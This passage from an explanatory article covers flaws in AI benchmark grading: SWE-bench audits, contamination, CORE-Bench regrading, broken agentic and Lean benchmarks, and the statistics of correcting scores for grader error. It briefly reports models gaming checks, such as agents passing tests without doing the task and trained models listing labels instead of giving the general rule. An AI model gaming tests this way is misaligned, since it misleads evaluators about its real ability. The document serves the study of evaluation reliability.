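- Others pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken something else.

A patch has to pass all of a task's tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this set in their launch announcements for about two years.

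The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to separate every correct patch from every wrong one. A correct patch may differ from theirs. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches that people had judged correct differed from the developers' code.

### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) suggests that faulty patches pass partly because the harness runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. A patch can therefore break something that other tests cover and still pass. In one task from the algebra library SymPy, a patch passed even though it didn't raise an error message correctly.

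The largest of these audits of passing patches is by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They used language models to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. A program finds lines of code that are relevant to the fix but that no test runs. A model writes tests for those lines.
2. A model writes altered versions of the fix that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really faulty. If a faulty version also passes the new tests, a model writes another test to catch it. If a correct version fails, a model loosens the test responsible.

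The process added effective tests to 50.2% of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues then retested 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average, and the agents changed places:

| Agent | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
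| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 | 3 |

UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add tests, strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks and lowered these four scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The measured share of wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test for them.

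Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. In one task from Django, a web framework, the issue asks for a new way to pass a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. 25 patches skip this step but passed the original tests, which only used text passwords. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. These patches would fail on such a password, so rejecting them is reasonable, but a stricter reviewer of the tests could call this an unstated requirement, because the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention such passwords.

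### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI looked for errors in the other direction. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
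|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | In a task from pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | In a SymPy task, the pull request fixed three issues, but the agent gets the description of only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The pylint task has the same fault as the `eggs_left` test above. If a patch solves the problem but doesn't define a function with the name the tests import, the run stops with an import error before any test starts.

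The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. Tests that reject correct patches are more common among such tasks, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible without knowing the hidden details, a perfect programmer who didn't know them would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure real progress.

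OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each model could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Narrow tests increase the advantage from contamination, since a model that has memorized the developers' fix can supply details that the tests require but the task omits. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

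Yu and colleagues retested patches that had passed, so their audit could only lower scores. OpenAI reviewed tasks that a model often failed, so it could find mainly errors that had made scores too low. Neither audit shows whether a given model's score is too high or too low overall.

Other organisations still run the benchmark, with warnings. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks that work properly on its own computers, so its scores are out of 484 rather than the full 500.

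### SWE-Bench Pro and what came after

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

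Tasks counted as broken if their tests were too strict, their instructions were incomplete or misleading, or their tests were so weak that unfinished work could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. About 30% of tasks were broken, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them because of weak tests, a lucky guess or memory.

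*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit that relied on Claude to analyze 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were very common. One task is to let users register on a forum without an email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, from the flipt project, the original developers wrote an "is not one of" check that did the same as "is one of". The tests contained the same mistake, so an agent had to write wrong code to pass.

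The company Datacurve ran a third audit while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), ran 10 model configurations three times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the runs Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had an interest in that result, but OpenAI's later audit also found about 30% of the tasks broken. The figures measure different things, since a broken task can still give the right verdict on a particular run.

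*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Other researchers therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its verdict on each task, along with a second score on the tasks that passed the review.

No single benchmark has taken SWE-bench's place. The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, leave out both Verified and Pro:

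| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 60.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% |

DeepSWE started with 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, and its instructions are less than half as long. For newer benchmarks, scores published under the same benchmark name can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gave GPT-6 Astra 68% on DeepSWE and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%, while OpenAI's results put Astra ahead. On 113 tasks, the gap in either set of results amounts to fewer than five tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the grading of its internal tasks.

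### CORE-Bench: from 78% to 95% by hand

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results. The agent gets the paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and then answers questions about the output. In late 2025, the benchmark's team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then tried the model with a different *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the model scored 78%.

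Carlini also noticed grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand, and the score rose to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account from December 2025, describes three kinds of fault:

- **Tolerances of zero.** The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the variation between runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as wrong.
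- **Unclear questions.** Some tasks allowed more than one reasonable interpretation, and the grader accepted only one.
- **A missing dataset.** One task needed a file from a web address that no longer worked. The team removed it.

The first two kinds affected eight tasks, and the team marked Opus 4.5's answers to all eight correct. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 35 correct answers out of 45 before the check and 42 out of 44 after it, and the two remaining failures were real.

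These faults did little harm when the best agents scored about 20%, because weak agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. As agents improve, grading errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Reading saved transcripts of failed tasks is a good way to find these errors.

The leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5. Other agents may also have lost marks on the eight tasks, so the 95% isn't comparable with the scores below it. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect than the regrading, but it doesn't help every model. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the team's own scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

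### Benchmarks that credit empty or wrong work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for benchmarks that test agents. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the skill it is meant to measure, and whether a passing grade means that the agent did the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found faults of the first kind in seven, faults of the second kind in seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results.

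In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service worker. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The expected database state is correct in these tasks, but matching it doesn't show whether the agent understood the rules. The grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

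Zhu and colleagues measured several other errors:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, tasks on websites | The string check ignores irrelevant extra text, and the model grader accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Random tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
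| CVE-Bench, attacks on web software | For one type of attack, the grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld fault and the missing dataset in CORE-Bench are both problems that arose after the benchmarks were released. An accurate grader can therefore become wrong without anyone editing it. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is published.

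For code, the checklist includes verifying the tests and measuring their coverage. For tasks that change an environment, it has three rules. The grader should accept every final state that a successful agent could reach. It should also check things the agent was supposed to leave alone. The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to match it. The egg order shows why the first two rules are needed together. Checking more of the database catches the agent that cancels everything, but it also makes the grader more likely to reject a harmless difference.

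Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, so a pass is weaker evidence that the task was done when the agent has had many chances to find out what passes.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Even a formal proof can be graded wrongly if the original problem was mistranslated into the formal language. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true. But the kernel can't check whether that theorem means the same as the original problem.

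Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five benchmarks of theorem proving in Lean. They looked for several kinds of fault:

- **Arithmetic that works differently.** Lean gives every subtraction and division a result. For natural numbers, 5 − 7 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can look right and mean something else.
- **Missing parts.** A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which both sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, so it is easier.
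- **Contradictory assumptions.** An early version of a CombiBench problem had conditions that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof was trivial.
- **Errors in the original problem.** One ProverBench problem has two variables the wrong way round, and even a perfect translation would be false.

Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. Many are harmless, such as a warning about division by zero when another condition rules it out. For 398 of the warnings, the audit has a machine-checked certificate that the statement is faulty. Half of these are for 199 ProverBench statements that used an unproved assumption. The audit also covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so its totals count some problems several times, and dividing 398 by 10,000 would not give a reliable error rate.

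The checks can't find every mistranslation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare the original problems with their Lean versions. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right, so people still have to review them.

Translation faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty statements, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, some translations were easier than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can have a plausible total score even though many of its verdicts are wrong.

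A translation that is easier than the original problem can also make a result look more important than it is. An AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of Problem 124, one of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. The proof was valid, but the Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody noticed until the system found an easy proof.

The software around the kernel can also cause errors. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 could make a proof appear to succeed although the kernel hadn't checked it in the ordinary way. It affected at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Harnesses can avoid this by using a corrected version and listing the assumptions behind each proof.

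An agent can produce many valid proofs without proving the main theorem. *ProofVMM* (2026) examined an AI agent's contribution to a Lean project. The kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none of them was needed for the main theorem, which remained unproved. The agent had spent several turns on results about 1,152 input vectors before it checked the project's description, which gave 1,152 as the number of coefficients in a polynomial.

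## How do parsing and grading errors combine in the reported score?

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the pipeline gives credit for 85% of the correct replies and 1% of the wrong ones. That gives credit to 680 correct replies and two wrong ones, so the reported score is 68.2% even though the model's true accuracy is 80%.

In general, let p be the true share of correct replies, s the share of correct replies that the pipeline credits, and f the share of wrong replies that it credits. The reported score R is

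$$R = ps + (1-p)f$$

The first term counts the correct replies that are still marked correct after parsing and grading, and the second counts the false positives. The formula treats a reply without a readable answer as wrong, though other policies are possible. It is exact if s and f come from the same replies as the score, and an estimate if they come from a different set.

### How the two stages contribute

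For a correct reply to get credit, the parser usually has to extract the intended answer and the grader has to accept it. If the parser extracts the intended answer from 95% of correct replies and the grader accepts 90% of those answers, then s, the share of correct replies that get credit, is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The 90% must be measured on answers that the parser extracted correctly. Testing the grader on tidy, hand-picked answers may give a different figure, because some answers, such as long formulas, can be hard both to parse and to grade.

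Multiplying the two rates leaves out lucky matches. Suppose the parser can't find the model's choice in 20% of replies to four-option questions and picks up a stray letter instead. If that letter is unrelated to the model's choice, it matches the key a quarter of the time. With a perfect grader, correct replies are then marked correct 85% of the time (s = 0.80 + 0.05), and wrong replies 5% of the time (f). A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 69%, compared with 64% if the parser returned nothing in those cases. Four of the five extra points come from replies that were correct, though the parser matched the key by chance.

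The stray letters that a parser mistakes for answers can be systematic. If a parser takes the "A" from "A common mistake" as the answer, the response is marked correct whenever the key is A and incorrect otherwise.

### What the formula does to comparisons

If two models have the same s and f, the reported gap between them is

$$R_1 - R_2 = (s-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.25. The better model still comes first, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance because the random variation in the scores doesn't shrink with it. Detecting the same lead takes roughly 1/(s − f)² times as many questions, or 38% more here. Statisticians call s − f *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a pipeline without errors and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

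Unequal error rates can reverse the order:

| | True accuracy | s | f | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.85 | 0.01 | 68.2% |
| Model B | 75% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 73.8% |

Model A is five points better than the other model but scores 5.6 points lower. It loses its lead if the pipeline credits less than about 92% of its correct replies. A small difference in how the two models write their answers, such as a habit of adding the option's text after its letter, is enough to cause this.

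False negatives matter most near the top of a benchmark. Even a model that answers every question correctly scores only s. The next table uses s = 0.96 and f = 0.01.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of reported failures that are really correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 27% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 66% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

A rate of scoring errors that hardly matters for a weak model can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes. This is why checking CORE-Bench by hand changed the score so much once an agent could do nearly all of its tasks.

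### How much do error rates differ between real models?

*BERT-as-a-Judge* tested 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks: six multiple-choice tests, four that required an answer from a given passage, and five made up of open-ended mathematics problems. Each request included an instruction to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer.

A regex extracted the text after that phrase. The grader then required an exact match for option letters, measured word overlap for answers from a passage, and used Math-Verify for mathematics. The researchers also used a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to label each reply correct or incorrect, given the question, the reference answer and the full reply. They treated these labels as the truth and subtracted the accuracy based on them from the regex pipeline's accuracy.

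They then split each difference into a parsing part and a matching part. The parsing part comes from correct replies in which the regex found no answer. The matching part covers the rest, including any wrong replies that got credit. Changes in the table are in percentage points, except in the last column, which gives the average change in a model's rank among the 36 models.

| Model | Benchmarks | Total change | Parsing | Matching | Places |
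|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Open mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Open mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | Up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Answer from a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | Down 1.5 |
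| Llama-3 70B | Answer from a passage | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | Up 6.5 |

Llama-3 70B lost most of its marks in mathematics because the regex couldn't find its answers. On MATH, the regex found no answer in 92.1% of its replies, compared with 18.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On the two AIME sets, the regex found no answer in any reply, so the 70B model scored zero, although the label model marked a third of its answers correct on one set and a tenth on the other. The 2,048-token limit on replies probably explains some of the failures on hard problems. But the smaller Llama had the same limit, so the gap between the two is more likely due to how the larger model worded its answers.

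Qwen-3 32B had the opposite problem. The regex nearly always found something after "Final answer:", but what it found often didn't match the key. The smallest Qwen-3 model, 0.6B, lost 20.8 points. From the 4B model upwards, the loss grew with size, from 3.2 points to 7.0, 19.3 and 23.8. On MMLU, the 32B model lost 27.9 points and the 4B model lost 3.1, so the larger model would have had to be almost 25 points better to stay ahead. Anyone using these scores to study how ability grows with size would also have been measuring formatting.

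A large loss doesn't always lower a model's rank. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on questions about a passage and still moved up, because most other models lost more.

Whether an error counts as parsing or matching depends partly on how the two are defined. In one example, Falcon-3 7B correctly ended its solution with "Final answer:" and the number 45 in a LaTeX box. The regex returned the number with its markup, and the grader didn't match this with 45. The researchers count that as a matching error, but a parser that removed the markup would also have fixed it. Some of Qwen-3 32B's 23.3 points may come from similar errors.

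The split does show which repairs would help. The researchers trained a small model, also called BERT-as-a-Judge, to grade whole replies. They tested it both as a replacement for the regex pipeline and as a fallback for replies in which the regex found nothing. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the label model:

| Benchmarks | Regex pipeline | Regex with fallback | Trained grader alone |
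|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answer from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Open mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The fallback helped little because most of the errors never reached it. When the regex returned any text, even badly formatted text, the pipeline kept the regex's result.

The regex pipeline raised some models' scores. Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points too high on GPQA and moved up 16 places. On the same benchmark, Llama-3 1B lost 3.8 points to parsing and gained 5.8 in matching. False positives can raise scores more on GPQA because the 36 models averaged only about 32% there, so f in the term (1 − p)f applies to about two thirds of the replies. These gains may come from the regex extracting the correct letter by chance, or from mistakes by the label model.

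The label model's mistakes make small differences in these results unreliable. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a sample and agreed with the label model 97.5% of the time. In a third of the disagreements, the reply was ambiguous enough to justify either verdict. Reading errors by people accounted for 19% of the disagreements, and reading errors by the model for 17%. Errors of this size can't explain a loss of 20 or 30 points, but they could easily produce Gemma-3 4B's gain of 0.3. According to a correction that the researchers derive, the trained grader's 97.7% on multiple choice would be nearer 95% if measured against human verdicts.

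### Which way do different graders err?

A grader that mostly rejects correct replies has a low s and an f near zero, while a lenient one has a high f. Gupta and Joshi compared the direction of errors across the studies in their survey. They concluded that it depends on what a grader checks and who built it, more than on the type of grader. Each type has a usual direction, but all of them have exceptions:

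| Grader | Usual error | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare answers | Reject correct replies | Rules that check only a stand-in for the real task accept wrong replies |
| Tests for code | Accept wrong programs | Tests that a language model wrote for repair tasks were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch |
| Language models | Accept wrong replies | AceMath-7B-RM mostly rejected correct ones |
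| Proof checkers | Accept valid proofs of a mistranslated statement | If the mistranslation can't be proved, every attempt fails |

A grading rule can check a proxy for the skill being tested. In one study's logic benchmark, models have to work out a general rule from examples, but the grader checks only the labels that the rule assigns. Some trained models listed the labels instead of giving a general rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

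Language model graders also accept some replies with no content, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase. The average false positive rate on such replies was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These rates don't apply to ordinary wrong answers, but they matter for benchmark scores when a tested model sometimes returns empty or broken replies, because a single average f can be much too low for that model.

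The same true accuracy can lead to very different scores under the two usual directions. The two MATH-500 graders described earlier are an example. With s = 0.896 and f = 0 for the rule-based checker, and s = 0.838 and f = 0.336 for the model grader, the formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy | Score from the rule-based checker | Score from the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
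| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

The rule-based checker understates every model, and it takes the most points from the best ones. The model grader overstates weak models and understates strong ones, so the gap of 70 points between the top and bottom rows shrinks to 35. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the accuracy at which the two errors cancel:

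$$p^* = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}$$

For this model grader, p* is 67.5%. Models below that point get scores that are too high, and models above it get scores that are too low. A grader with fixed error rates can therefore look lenient when tested on weak models and harsh when tested on strong ones.

Having the model answer each question several times doesn't remove these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard the questions were. Still, if a reference answer has an awkward form, the checker will probably reject most of the correct replies to that question, however many there are.

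### Working back to the true accuracy

Anyone who knows s and f can solve the formula for p:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{R-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In medical terms, s is the test's *sensitivity* and 1 − f is its *specificity*. For Model A above, the corrected score is (0.682 − 0.01)/0.84 = 80%. For Model B, it is (0.7375 − 0.01)/0.97 = 75%. These match the models' true accuracies and put Model A back ahead of Model B.

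Evaluators have to estimate s and f from a *calibration set*, a sample of replies that both people and the pipeline have graded. The estimate of s is the share of replies people marked correct that the pipeline credits, and the estimate of f is the share of replies people marked wrong that the pipeline credits.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a recent example. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and people labelled 164 pairs for calibration. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so s was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. The researchers then corrected the model's results on a set of 65,704 pairs. Their main stated assumption is that the error rates are the same across the whole set.

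*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction only works if s is greater than f. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the score contains no information about p. The formula can also give impossible values. If GPT-5.4 had called only 3% of pairs similar, fewer than its false positives alone should produce, the corrected share would have been slightly negative. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1 for this reason.

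A reported fault rate of zero can't be corrected for the faults a grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations with transaction agents for faults and reported a fault rate of 0% in one batch. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If it had reported 2% with no false alarms, dividing by one fifth would have suggested a true rate of about 10%. But zero divided by any sensitivity is zero, so the paper concludes that only independent human checks could show how many faults the batch contained. The factor of five is also rough, because it comes from kinds of fault, while the reported rate counts single turns of a conversation.

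### Why the corrected score has a wider interval

An uncorrected score has random error because the questions are a sample. A corrected score also inherits the uncertainty in s and f, and dividing by s − f magnifies all of it. If n is the number of test replies, and the calibration set has m₁ correct replies and m₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n} + \hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(s-f)^2}$$

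Suppose Model A has 1,000 test replies and a separate calibration set of 160 correct replies and 40 wrong ones. The ordinary 95% interval for its raw score is 68.2% plus or minus 2.9 points, which excludes the true value of 80%. The corrected interval, 80% plus or minus 6.3 points, includes the true value but is too wide to confirm a five-point lead over Model B.

Even an unlimited number of test questions would reduce the margin only a little, to 5.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human verdicts. If the 200 replies are a random sample of the model's replies, the share that people marked correct is also an estimate of the model's accuracy. That share is 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points, which is slightly smaller than the corrected score's margin in this example.

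Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction improves precision. A grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong replies must grade at least 85.4% of each correctly. Below that, the same human labels give a more precise estimate on their own, however many replies the grader processes. With a 90% accurate grader, the corrected score is more precise when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, none of the seven language models they tested as graders was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

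The wider interval is still better than the ordinary one, as their simulations show. With s = 0.9, f = 0.3, 1,000 test replies and 200 calibration replies, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

Evaluators can also narrow the interval by choosing which replies people label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong replies to roughly estimate s and f. If the pipeline credits most test replies, or makes most of its mistakes on correct ones, the remaining labels should go mainly to correct replies.

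### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human verdicts more directly. It starts with the accuracy that people found in the calibration set, Ȳ, and adjusts it by the difference between the pipeline's score on the test replies and its score on the calibration replies:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{cal}})$$

In the simplest version, λ is 1. Suppose people mark 80% of Model A's calibration replies correct, while the pipeline marks 70% of all the calibration replies and 68.2% of the test replies correct. The test replies seem to be 1.8 points worse than the calibration replies, so the estimate is 80% minus 1.8 points, or 78.2%.

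A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a poor grader, λ approaches zero and the estimate falls back on the human verdicts, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable. For Model A, PPI++ would have a margin of about 4.2 points:

| Method, for Model A | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Raw score from 1,000 replies | ±2.9 points, around the wrong value |
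| 200 human verdicts alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods in general and also finds PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

The extra precision depends on a calibration set that resembles the test set. Lee and colleagues consider the case where the pipeline's error rates stay the same but accuracy differs between the calibration and test replies. Suppose 75% of the calibration replies are correct but only 50% of the test replies are. With their simulated grader, the simplest version of prediction-powered inference then estimates the test accuracy at 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 50%, because it takes only s and f from the calibration set, not the accuracy.

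### When the error rates differ between models

Despite that robustness, values of s and f measured once may not hold for every model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* shows that the pipeline often treats different models' replies differently. Measuring s and f separately for each model avoids this problem but requires much more human labelling.

If someone corrects Model A's score with Model B's error rates, the estimate is off by

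$$\text{bias} = \frac{p_A(s_A-s_B) + (1-p_A)(f_A-f_B)}{s_B-f_B}$$

In the earlier example, this is 0.80 × (0.85 − 0.98)/0.97, or −10.7 points. Model A's corrected score is 69.3% and Model B's is 75%. The correction slightly widens the false lead, and the result now looks more trustworthy because it has been corrected.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B read the reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key instead of human labels to determine whether each answer was correct. A third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing.

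In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the grader, most methods got this wrong:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

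Mistral Large credited 98.8% of Qwen's correct replies but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also credited more than 60% of both models' wrong replies. For Gemma, s − f, the gap between the shares of correct and wrong replies credited, was therefore only 0.09. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%. Using Gemma's own rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly but not the size.

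Biology was the worst case, but its warning signs were clearer than those in mathematics. The true difference between the two models in mathematics was only 0.3 points, and the calibration data showed no clear difference between their values of s − f. Using Qwen's error rates for both models still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point.

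Errors can also cancel by luck when two models are compared. In law, the two models scored 72.3% and 69.8% under Mistral Large's raw verdicts, but their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were more than double the true values, yet the gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6.

These graders were unusually weak because they had no reference answer and couldn't see the final letter. A pipeline with a reference answer usually has a larger s − f, so dividing by it magnifies errors less, but the numerator of the bias formula is still a problem, as Models A and B show. Fiedler used only replies with a readable answer, so none of these differences came from missing answers. In an ordinary benchmark run, differences in parsing failures would add to them.

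### What to report with a model-graded score

Fiedler's guidance for reporting scores from model graders covers these points:

- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- whether the purpose is to estimate one model's accuracy or to compare models, since a comparison needs stronger evidence;
- how many replies people labelled, and whether these came from every model or only one;
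- a confidence interval, with the sources of uncertainty it includes;
- the estimates of s, f and s − f, with their intervals;
- for comparisons, how much s − f differs between the models.

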